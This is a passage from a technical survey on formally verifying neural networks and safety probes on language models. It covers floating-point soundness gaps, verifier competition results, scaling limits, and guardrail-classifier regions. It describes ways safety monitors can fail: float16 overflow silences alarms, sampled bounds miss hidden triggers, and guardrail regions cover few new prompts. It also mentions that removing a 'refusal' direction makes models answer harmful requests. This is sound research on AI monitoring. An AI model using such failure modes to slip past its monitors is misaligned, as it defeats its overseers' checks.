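The undecidability results do not apply to a deployed language model, because it has a maximum context length and stores every number in 32 bits or fewer. Running the model on every possible prompt would show whether a probe ever fires, but there are far too many prompts to do this in practice.

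The hardness results also have limited relevance to any single model. They describe how the required computation grows in the worst case as networks or texts get larger, but GPT-2 is a single network. It may have a short proof of a useful property even though the general problem is intractable. Similarly, Ataei's hardness theorem for a single attention head leaves open whether trained heads are easy cases. Unless P = NP, the theorems do rule out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network, so any practical tool has to give up at least one of these properties.

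### What a method can give up

Giving up completeness is the safest choice. The user may get no answer, but can rely on the answer "verified".

Some methods give up soundness by replacing a proved bound with the worst value seen in a sample. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, spreads test points over the input set, uses optimisation to make the most extreme outputs more extreme, and reports "verified" if none of the outputs it finds violates the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". At least one certificate for GPT-2, which a later section examines, relies on a sampled estimate of a remainder term. Sampling works well when outputs vary smoothly, but it can easily miss a violation caused by a rare trigger, and hidden triggers are a major reason for wanting proofs about language models.

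Verifiers can also be unsound by mistake. In the competition, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. One tool had 955 such results, partly because a bug spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) addresses one source of error, mistakes in a verifier's mathematical rules. Its program uses a logic solver to check that each rule, such as CROWN's upper line for a ReLU, always bounds the true values, whatever network the verifier is applied to. The check covers the rules as written in a special language, not the large code libraries that implement them. One longer-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is to require tools to accompany every "verified" verdict with a proof that an independent program could check.

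A probabilistic certificate does not cover the worst case. Two competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer such certificates based on a statistical method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the method uses the probe's highest score on 999 randomly drawn prompts as the bound. If another prompt is drawn from the same source, each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new prompt's score exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

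That guarantee holds no matter how large the model is. But on a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, it would allow 100,000 exceptions daily. Like other bounds from random sampling, it also doesn't cover prompts chosen by an attacker. Certificates that describe hidden states by a mixture of Gaussian distributions have a similar limitation.

### Real numbers and the arithmetic that runs

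A verifier can also prove something about a slightly different network from the one that people use. Most verifiers analyse the network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the 32-bit format float32, the next number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} + 2$. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ therefore gives $2^{24}$ again, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the steps:

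$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

Graphics processors split long sums into parts and compute the parts in parallel, and the split can change with the hardware, the software and the number of prompts in a batch.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact value. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this interval may still not contain the deployed network's output. If a verifier adds the numbers above in the second order, it gets an interval that contains only the exact sum, 1, but a machine that adds them in the first order outputs 0.

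Szász and colleagues show that such gaps exist for every standard floating-point format and rounding mode if the machine may add in any order. Linear bounds have the same problem because they reduce to interval bounds for plain sums, and a separate proof covers zonotopes. Using greater precision in the verifier doesn't help, because it still bounds the exact value instead of the value the deployed network computes. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably produce the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

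They also tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on image classifiers that they had altered to behave differently under different arithmetic. Every configuration wrongly certified some of these networks. One of the networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. An ordinary trained network is very unlikely to behave like this, so the result matters most when a user doesn't trust the source of the weights.

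If the deployed system always adds in the same known order, the gap can be closed. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows that order and uses the same precision and rounding rules. A classical result from numerical analysis suggests another option. Barring overflow, the computed sum of $n$ numbers differs from the exact sum, whatever the order, by at most about

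$$(n - 1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ for float32. In the example this is about 4, so a verifier that widened its interval by this amount would get a range from −3 to 5, which includes both possible outputs. For weights chosen to exploit rounding, the widening would be large and the verifier would return "unknown", which is the appropriate answer. In a deep model, however, the extra width would accumulate from layer to layer, on top of the slack that the relaxations already cause.

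### How the competition checks counterexamples

Counterexamples have a similar problem, because a tool may report a violation that disappears when someone else runs the network. Earlier editions of the competition therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, which could make both answers to a query correct. Suppose a network returns its input, which may range from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005. The property is true, but if the judges accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, then 1.0001 is a valid counterexample.

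Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the original conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime and check the output. A clear violation counts as correct and can refute another tool's claim to have proved the property. If the output satisfies the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets full points, but its result can't refute another tool's claim.

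Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference run is itself a floating-point computation, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may count as valid on one system and invalid on another. The new rules make the verdicts reproducible within the competition but don't establish how the network would behave on other hardware.

### Probe verdicts when the arithmetic varies

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how much these effects matter for probes on real language models. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, in float32 and the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri applied the same probe to the hidden states from two runs on the same text and counted how often the probe's classification changed.

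At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. In float32, none of 201,960 verdicts changed when only the batch size varied, including verdicts from probes on generated text. In other settings, the verdicts that changed were for examples very close to the probe's threshold, and they changed in both directions about equally often.

Verdicts were less stable on generated text. At the twentieth generated token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, mainly because the text itself had changed. In bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the token at that position in 25% of cases, because a tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the model then continues from different text. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens and in 0.15% of cases where the recorded tokens matched.

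These results are reassuring for probes on prompts, but the tasks were fairly easy. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work on harder data and their thresholds are set to allow very few false alarms. Production systems may also use larger and more irregular batches than the study did.

One configuration, Gemma in float16, failed because some hidden values exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can represent, and 80% of the stored results were no longer valid numbers. A proof about the exact network would still be correct, but the deployed probe would have no usable score. Under the usual rules for floating-point comparisons, "score above threshold" would then be false, so a monitor that relies on this test alone would never raise an alarm.

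### The margin a certificate would need

A certificate for the exact network can carry over to the deployed one if it includes a large enough margin. Let $h$ be the exact hidden state and $\tilde h$ the one that the deployed model computes, and suppose they differ by at most a fraction $\eta$ of the length of $h$. For a linear probe, the scores then satisfy

$$|s(\tilde h) - s(h)| = |w \cdot (\tilde h - h)| \le \eta\,\|w\|\,\|h\|$$

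This ignores the much smaller rounding error in the probe's own calculation. To guarantee that the deployed score stays below 0, the verifier must therefore prove that the exact score stays below $-\eta\,\|w\|\,\|h\|$ for every input in the set.

Khatri's measurements indicate how large $\eta$ might be. The table shows the margin for a hidden state of length 100 and a probe with $\|w\| = 1$, calculated from the median change when only the batch size varies.

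| Format | Median change in hidden state | Margin needed | Verdicts changed at the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.5% to 1.3% | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.14% |
| float16 | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.018% |
| float32 | 0.00005% or less | 0.00005 or less | 0 |

The margin covers the worst case, in which the whole change lies along the probe direction. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a change of the same size in a random direction would typically move the score only about 1/64 as much. This helps explain why so few verdicts changed in bfloat16 even though the hidden states moved by around 1%.

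The values of $\eta$ in the table, however, are measured medians rather than proved bounds, and they compare two deployed runs instead of a deployed run with the exact network. A certificate that used them would not be sound at this step. For soundness, the verifier would have to bound the rounding error through every layer. This looks difficult in bfloat16, because Ataei's accuracy guarantee is informative only for perturbations up to about 0.4% of a token vector's length, and a change of 1% already exceeds that. In float32 the noise is thousands of times smaller, and rounding would probably add little to the margin the verifier already needs.

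For generated text, the proof needs a margin on the probe's score and must also show that rounding cannot change which token the model chooses at each step. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. Khatri recommends either using software that gives the same result for every batch size or rerunning the finished text through the model deterministically before applying the probe. Rerunning the text makes it a fixed prompt, so a certificate would no longer depend on how the model chose its tokens.

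## How far the methods reach in size and depth

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small's 124 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGGNet16 benchmark. The same tool settled only 61.5% of the queries in the competition's dedicated transformer benchmark, where the networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters.

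### Results of the 2026 competition

The main track had 3,373 queries on 467 networks. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on a GPU with 24 GB of memory, and the other three used only CPUs. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 queries (94%) correctly, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108. The table, based on results from Ladner and colleagues, shows the share of queries that α,β-CROWN and the third-placed tool, PyRAT, answered correctly.

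| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |
| safeNLP (sentence vectors) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 96.9% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% | 59.5% |
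| Tiny ImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 55% |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |

These percentages depend partly on how the designers chose the queries. For the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ViT benchmarks, they removed images that a plain CROWN-style pass could verify, so the percentages describe harder cases. A correct answer can also be that the property fails. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 queries (61%), so the classifier gives a wrong answer somewhere in each of those boxes around paraphrases.

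The two networks in the ViT benchmark process an image as a sequence of patches, much as a language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. One has two layers and uses 4 patches per image, and the other has three layers and uses 16. The designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation subtracts and divides by fixed constants, so it is linear and avoids the data-dependent division that loosens bounds in language models. Both networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For each query, the verifier must determine whether the classification stays the same when every pixel value may change by up to 1/255.

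Another tool, ACT, has an official score of 100% on this benchmark, usually taking about a second per query, but there are reasons to doubt this result. The designers had removed images they could successfully attack, so there would rarely be a counterexample to a wrong "verified" answer. Ladner and colleagues note that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also settled only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries, and the organisers counted ten of its results on other benchmarks as incorrect. This doesn't prove that its verdicts on the transformers are wrong, but 61.5% is the safer figure for what current tools can do.

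SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted counterexamples, tests for this kind of error. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of its 60 properties, found counterexamples to 45, and gave an incorrect result on the last one. Vibecheck proved the same 14 and found 39 counterexamples, with no incorrect results. CORA found no counterexamples, but it left those queries unanswered, as a sound tool should, instead of reporting "verified". NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results. ACT did not take part, and the benchmark would not have tested its handling of transformers because the networks contain no attention layers.

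### Why small networks can be harder than large ones

VGGNet16 has so many parameters mainly because one linear layer connects 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons, which takes about 103 million weights. Verifiers handle linear layers exactly, so these weights use memory but introduce no new approximation error. The properties also differ widely in how much of the input can change, from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. A small change to one pixel leaves most neurons stable. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 properties in under 30 seconds each and needed about 18 minutes for each of the other three.

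The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split a low-dimensional input set into small pieces. The TLL networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools solved every query. The image benchmark MetaRoom has networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries. Its images change as a camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

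A large input set can make even a tiny network hard to verify. LSNC-ReLU has 275 parameters, but its properties cover broad regions of a drone's possible states instead of small balls around recorded examples. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, another benchmark, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes a property harder to prove even though the network's output stays the same for every input.

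By these measures, language models are hard to verify. An embedding ball over ten tokens in GPT-2 small has 7,680 inputs, which is between the input counts of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks. A ball over all 1,024 positions has 786,432 inputs, about five times as many as VGGNet16. GPT-2 small also has twelve attention layers, while the competition's vision transformers have two or three, and it has about 1,600 times as many parameters as they do. Beam-501B-A23B, the model in the probe study by Alfano and colleagues, has about 4,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, if the 501B in its name is its parameter count.

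### What fills the memory

A verifier stores much more than the network's weights. CROWN's backward pass stores a matrix of coefficients that expresses the neurons it is bounding in terms of an earlier layer. α-CROWN adds adjustable slopes for each unstable neuron, with separate slopes for different bounds. Branch and bound multiplies the number of slopes, because each case that the verifier processes in parallel has its own set.

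Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two 48 GB graphics processors to test whether two techniques for training large models on several processors could also help with verification. Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the processors. For a network with one extremely wide hidden layer, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per processor. Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer's weights just before using them. It produced bounds that were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single processor and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

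Adding branch and bound eliminated the memory saving from dividing the weights between processors. A digit classifier with 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 cases at a time, nearly all of it for the slopes. With two processors, each used slightly more memory than a single processor had, because of the overhead of exchanging data. One of the competition's vision transformers, with 0.3 MB of weights, peaked at about 1 GB. A larger image network had 95 MB of weights and over 4 GB of slopes.

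Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore name dividing the slopes among processors as the next step. Processing fewer cases at a time also reduces memory use. With batches of 512 cases instead of 4,096, the digit classifier needed only about 210 MB, but smaller batches make the verifier slower.

### An estimate for GPT-2

A rough calculation illustrates how the coefficient matrices would grow in a language model. Suppose every embedding in a full-length GPT-2 small prompt may vary, and the verifier wants to express every coordinate of the residual stream at one layer as a linear function of the inputs. There are $1{,}024 \times 768 = 786{,}432$ coordinates and as many inputs. With four bytes per number, as in float32, one dense matrix takes

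$$786{,}432^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes},$$

or 2.5 terabytes. The model's weights take about 0.5 GB, so this single matrix is about 5,000 times as large. The table repeats the calculation for other input sets and for a model of width 4,096, the width of Llama-3.1-8B.

| What may vary | Width 768 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in a 1,024-token prompt | 2.5 TB | 70 TB |
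| Only the first token of a 1,024-token prompt | 2.4 GB | 69 GB |
| All tokens in a ten-token prompt | 0.24 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Only the last token of any prompt | 0.0024 GB | 0.067 GB |

If only one token varies, the matrix needs 768 columns instead of 786,432. If that token is the last one, most of the rows are unnecessary too, because the earlier positions in a decoder-only model don't depend on it.

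These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and a real tool could avoid storing the full matrix. Nearly half of its entries are zero because no position depends on later tokens. The verifier could also compute the matrix in strips of 10,000 rows. Each strip would take about 31 GB, and 79 strips would cover one layer. This would reduce memory use but take a long time, because every row requires a separate backward pass through all the earlier layers.

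The full calculation would need more than this one matrix per layer. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per position, four times the width of the residual stream, so bounding all of them by the same method takes a matrix of about 10 terabytes. The attention heads in one block compute another 6.3 million scores for a full-length prompt, each a sum of 64 products. The final backward pass from a linear probe's score needs only one row, or about 3 MB. Most of the memory goes to the bounds on hidden neurons, which the verifier needs before it can run that pass.

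For short prompts, memory is not the obstacle to a useful proof. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 small gives matrices that fit easily on a single graphics processor, at least before the verifier adds slopes and cases.

### How looseness grows with depth

In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, tensor parallelism groups the layers into pairs, called sharded zones, and splits the hidden neurons inside each zone between the processors. Bounding those neurons with a backward pass would require the processors to exchange data at every step, so the implementation uses interval bounds, which need fewer resources.

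The comparison with ordinary CROWN used digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer and pixel changes of up to 0.02. With one zone, the bounds agreed to about seven decimal places. With two zones, they were off by about 2.5 in one network and by 4.0 to 5.6 in another. With three zones, they were off by 750 to 792 in the only such network tested. All the bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by 750 cannot prove that a probe's score stays below its threshold unless the score is very far below it.

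The cause is the compounding error of interval bounds, which the earlier toy network shows if one removes the ReLUs. A layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_1 - x_2)$, and applying the same layer again gives $(2x_1, 2x_2)$. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true range after $k$ layers, for even $k$, is $\pm 2^{k/2}$. Intervals add the absolute values each time and give $\pm 2^k$, so they overestimate by a factor of

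$$\frac{2^k}{2^{k/2}} = 2^{k/2}.$$

The overestimate is a factor of 2 after two layers and 4,096 after 24, the number of attention and MLP steps in GPT-2 small. It grows faster in wider layers, by a factor of 256 every two layers for a 256-by-256 matrix with the same structure. The measured error grew by a factor of roughly 140 to 190 between the networks with two and three zones, which differ by two layers. Trained weights are less regular than this matrix, and the real networks contain ReLUs, so the similarity is only a rough check on the explanation.

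Full CROWN avoids much of this growth, but linear bounds still loosen as transformers get deeper, and the radii that Shi and colleagues could certify shrank accordingly. The methods that need the least memory lose accuracy fastest as layers are added, while the more accurate methods need the large matrices estimated above. Zhang and colleagues have nevertheless applied a different construction to all twelve blocks of GPT-2 small. A later section examines their certificates.

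### How many cases branching creates

Branch and bound can tighten a loose bound, but Zhou and colleagues say that its efficiency depends heavily on how many cases the verifier can discard early. On the small digit classifier, ten rounds of splitting produced 49,888 cases.

If the verifier had to split 50 neurons in every combination, it would have to check $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$. At a million cases per second, this would take about 36 years. Adding hardware helps little, because doubling the number of processors lets the verifier split only one more neuron in the same time.

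In GPT-2 small, a ten-token prompt involves 368,640 MLP neurons. Even if all but one in a thousand were almost linear over the input set, about 370 nonlinear neurons would remain, along with the products and exponentials in the attention heads. Branching may still succeed if a few splits tighten the bound enough, but it cannot compensate for loose bounds throughout a deep network.

The competition also shows that branching can fail on networks trained to make proofs easier. One benchmark has 60 queries about six such image classifiers, chosen to include 18 queries that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to finish in 1,000 seconds. With about six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN again did best, settling 38. PyRAT settled 16, and the intentionally simple entry, which uses linear bounds without branching, proved none of the properties.

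### What training for verifiability buys and costs

The six classifiers in that benchmark come from certified training, which includes provable bounds in the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did. The specific method combines interval bounds with training on attacked images. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on unaltered test images and the share of images for which α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier stays correct under every permitted change.

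| Images and pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

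A proof for two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images is a substantial achievement, but accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. Training the same network for changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. The results don't include a conventionally trained version, so they don't show how much accuracy the network loses when trained for 2/255.

For changes of 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one on ordinary images, but the verifier proves fewer of its images robust and times out more than twice as often. If every image that timed out were robust, the share of robust images would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The standard network is therefore easier to verify, but these results don't establish which network is more robust.

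Evidence for text comes from much smaller models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studies two-layer recurrent models of width 64. These models summarise earlier text in a running state instead of using attention. For ordinarily trained models, interval bounds were 100 to 100,000 times too wide and certified nothing when words could be replaced by synonyms. The models' true accuracy under such replacements could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

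Certified training met the study's main criterion for only one of the architectures. For Mamba, a recurrent architecture that some language models use, it produced certificates, but two of three training runs ended with less than 78% accuracy on unaltered text. Some of the models could retain information for only a fixed number of tokens, a restriction that would make a language model much less useful on long documents. None of the models was pretrained, so it remains unclear whether certified training could be added to an existing language model without unacceptable drawbacks.

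## Regions of activation space and the activations that prompts can produce

Bounds loosen as they pass through attention layers, so some researchers skip those layers and verify only the last part of the model, over a region of activations at a late layer. If that part is a linear classifier, verification takes a single sum, however large the model is. They must still show that the region contains the hidden states that the relevant prompts can produce.

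Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used this approach on a network from the carmaker Audi that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network's output never steers the car left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a probe on a late layer to recognise such roads. The verifier then searched for values of that layer at which the probe detects a right bend and the network's output steers the car left.

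The proof is sound if the search covers every value the layer can take on any image. Bounds computed from the input pixels would guarantee this, but they can be too loose. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the layer's values on training images from a stretch of German motorway and searched only within the recorded ranges. Provided that the layer's values on new images stay within those ranges, they could prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests going straight ahead. While the car is driving, a monitor has to check the layer's values and raise a warning when one falls outside its range.

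### The guardrail-classifier study

In May 2026, Kezins and colleagues applied the idea to guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful conversations so that a system can block them. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each takes the last layer's hidden state $h$ at one token and computes a score between 0 and 1:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To define a region of harm, they ran 10,000 toxic examples from the dataset ToxiGen through each classifier and recorded the hidden states. They rotated the axes to match the main directions in which these points spread, then drew the smallest box around all of them. They wanted to prove that $p(h)$ exceeds the classifier's threshold everywhere in the box.

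This needs no approximation. The score rises with $w \cdot h + b$, and each coordinate contributes to that sum separately. If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the minimum is

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i)$$

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, $b$ is 0, and the box encloses two examples, $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 2)$. The weighted sums for the examples are 2 and 4, but the sum at the worst corner, $(1, 2)$, is 0. If the classifier requires a sum above 1, both examples pass, but the box fails because of that corner, which is 2 units from each example.

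Kezins and colleagues found a violation in every configuration of all three classifiers, including when they divided the examples into clusters with a box around each and when they tried a lower threshold, where one was available.

For the single boxes, this result was certain in advance because each box contains all 10,000 examples, and some of those, including a list of sexist stereotypes, score far below the threshold. Running the classifiers on the examples is enough to find these real misclassifications. The clustered boxes are harder to interpret because the clustering method can set isolated points aside as noise. The low-scoring examples may therefore lie outside those boxes, and the violations there may be in empty corners.

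A tighter shape would not have changed the result. *NLP Verification* describes the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing a set of points, as the ideal choice but finds it infeasible to compute in many dimensions. A linear classifier can be checked over the hull without computing it, because the lowest score in the hull always occurs at one of the original points. Checking the 10,000 examples therefore shows whether the property holds throughout the hull.

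Kezins and colleagues also modelled the toxic examples as a mixture of one to three Gaussian distributions. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is itself Gaussian, so a formula gives the share of the modelled distribution above the threshold $\tau$:

$$\sum_c \pi_c\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c - t}{\sigma_c}\right), \qquad t = \ln\frac{\tau}{1 - \tau}$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the weight of component $c$, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w \cdot h + b$ within it, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

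| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic examples | Caught in a test with 100 toxic prompts | Gaussian coverage | Coverage at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86% | 55% | 100% |

Like other probabilistic certificates, the coverage gives no guarantee about the worst case. Ranking the classifiers by coverage also gives a different order from the test, which suggests that the Gaussian model fits poorly or that the 100 test prompts are unrepresentative. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples score above the threshold would estimate the same share without assuming a shape for the distribution. BERT's 100% requires a threshold of 0.13, at which the classifier also flags 59 of the 100 benign test prompts.

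### Which prompts a proof would cover

A proof over a region fitted to a sample covers only prompts whose hidden states fall inside that region. To measure how often new prompts do, Kezins and colleagues built the boxes from 9,900 examples and tested them on the remaining 100 from the same dataset. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new toxic prompts, and Llama's contained 23%. Using several smaller boxes raised Llama's figure to at most 28%.

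Kezins and colleagues attribute the low figure to the larger model spreading harmful content over a vast region. The number of dimensions explains much of it. A new point lies outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones in any given coordinate with probability 2/9,901. If the coordinates are independent, the chance of being inside on all 4,096 of Llama's is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{9{,}901}\right)^{4096} \approx 0.44$$

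With 768 coordinates, as in GPT-2, the calculation gives 0.86, close to the measured 83%. Llama's result is worse than the calculation predicts, perhaps partly because the researchers fitted the axes to the same 9,900 points.

A monitor can check whether a new prompt's activations fall in the region, as in the Audi study. This has no benefit when only a linear classifier comes after the region, because computing the score directly from the hidden state takes less work than checking 4,096 ranges. The method is more useful when many layers come after the region, or when designers want assurance before deployment.

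A violation in the region may not correspond to any prompt either, and Kezins and colleagues could not translate their corners back into text.

### Why boxes fail in thousands of dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has $d$ independent coordinates, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a probe gives them all the same weight $w$. The probe's score then has standard deviation $w\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because independent variations partly cancel. In a box that extends 3 standard deviations either side of the mean, the worst corner moves every coordinate by $3\sigma$ in the harmful direction at once, which shifts the score by $3w\sigma d$. Measured in standard deviations of the score, the worst corner lies at a distance of

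$$\frac{3\,w\,\sigma\,d}{w\,\sigma\sqrt{d}} = 3\sqrt{d}$$

For $d = 4{,}096$ this is 192. If the scores are normally distributed, a value this extreme has a probability of about $10^{-8000}$, yet a proof over the box has to exclude it. Among 10,000 real examples, the most extreme score would typically be about 4 standard deviations from the mean.

The same box is also too small to contain most of the points. A normally distributed coordinate stays within 3 standard deviations of its mean 99.73% of the time, but all 4,096 do so only about once in 64,000 cases. A box that contains 99% of the points must extend about 4.7 standard deviations each way, and the score at its worst corner is then 300 standard deviations from the mean score.

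Unequal weights lower the figure of 192. It drops to about 153 if the weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and to 3 only if the probe uses a single coordinate. An ellipsoid avoids the corners, but it needs a radius of about $\sqrt{d} = 64$ standard deviations to contain typical points, so its worst point is still about 64 standard deviations away.

Recording more quantities can tighten a region. Cheng and colleagues found plain boxes too loose, so they also recorded the range of the difference between each pair of neighbouring neurons. For a linear probe, the most effective quantity to add would be the probe's own score, but this would make the proof circular because the region's definition would already include the bound that the verifier is supposed to prove.

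### Distinct prompts give distinct hidden states

A model with a limited context length accepts finitely many prompts, so its reachable activations are separate points in a continuous space. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no two prompts produce the same hidden state at the last token. The proof requires every component of the model to be real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, which is true of GELU but not ReLU. It also requires that the initial weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training takes finitely many gradient steps with step sizes below 1.

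For two prompts $x$ and $x'$, consider the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \|h_\theta(x) - h_\theta(x')\|^2$$

This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero for all weights, because at least one choice of weights separates the prompts. If the prompts differ before the last token, one such choice uses an attention head to copy information from the first position where they differ. Random initial weights fall in a set with no volume with probability zero. A gradient step can move weights into such a set only from starting points that also form a set with no volume, so training preserves the result.

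Somebody could still build a model in which two different prompts produce the same activations, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no such collisions. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions by finding the matching token at each position in turn. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering a prompt efficiently from the last hidden state alone remains an open problem.

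The theorem assumes exact real numbers. If GPT-2 small runs with 16-bit numbers, a hidden state has 12,288 bits and can take at most $2^{12288} \approx 10^{3699}$ values. The model accepts about $10^{4814}$ prompts, so some of them must share a hidden state, and the theorem does not strictly hold at this precision. Nobody is likely to come across two such prompts.

The theorem implies that if a reachable activation violates the property being verified, only one prompt produces that activation. It does not help determine which activations are reachable, and it gives no minimum distance between reachable activations.

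### Steered activations match no prompt

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Removing a "refusal" direction, for instance, can make a chat model answer harmful requests that it would normally decline. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on the injectivity theorem to prove that, with probability one, no prompt produces the same hidden state as steering does.

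The proof covers random vectors and the usual kind of steering vector, which is the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of prompts. If someone instead chooses a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's hidden state at one position, the hidden states almost surely differ at the next token.

For the result on differences of averages, each set must also contain at least two prompts, the prompts must not all have the same length, and no position can have the same token in every prompt in a set. Mishra and colleagues consider these conditions realistic. As written, the last condition fails for chat models whose template starts every prompt with the same marker, but the proof seems to need only a weaker condition.

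In experiments on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, SIPIT recovered prompts from ordinary hidden states but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt.

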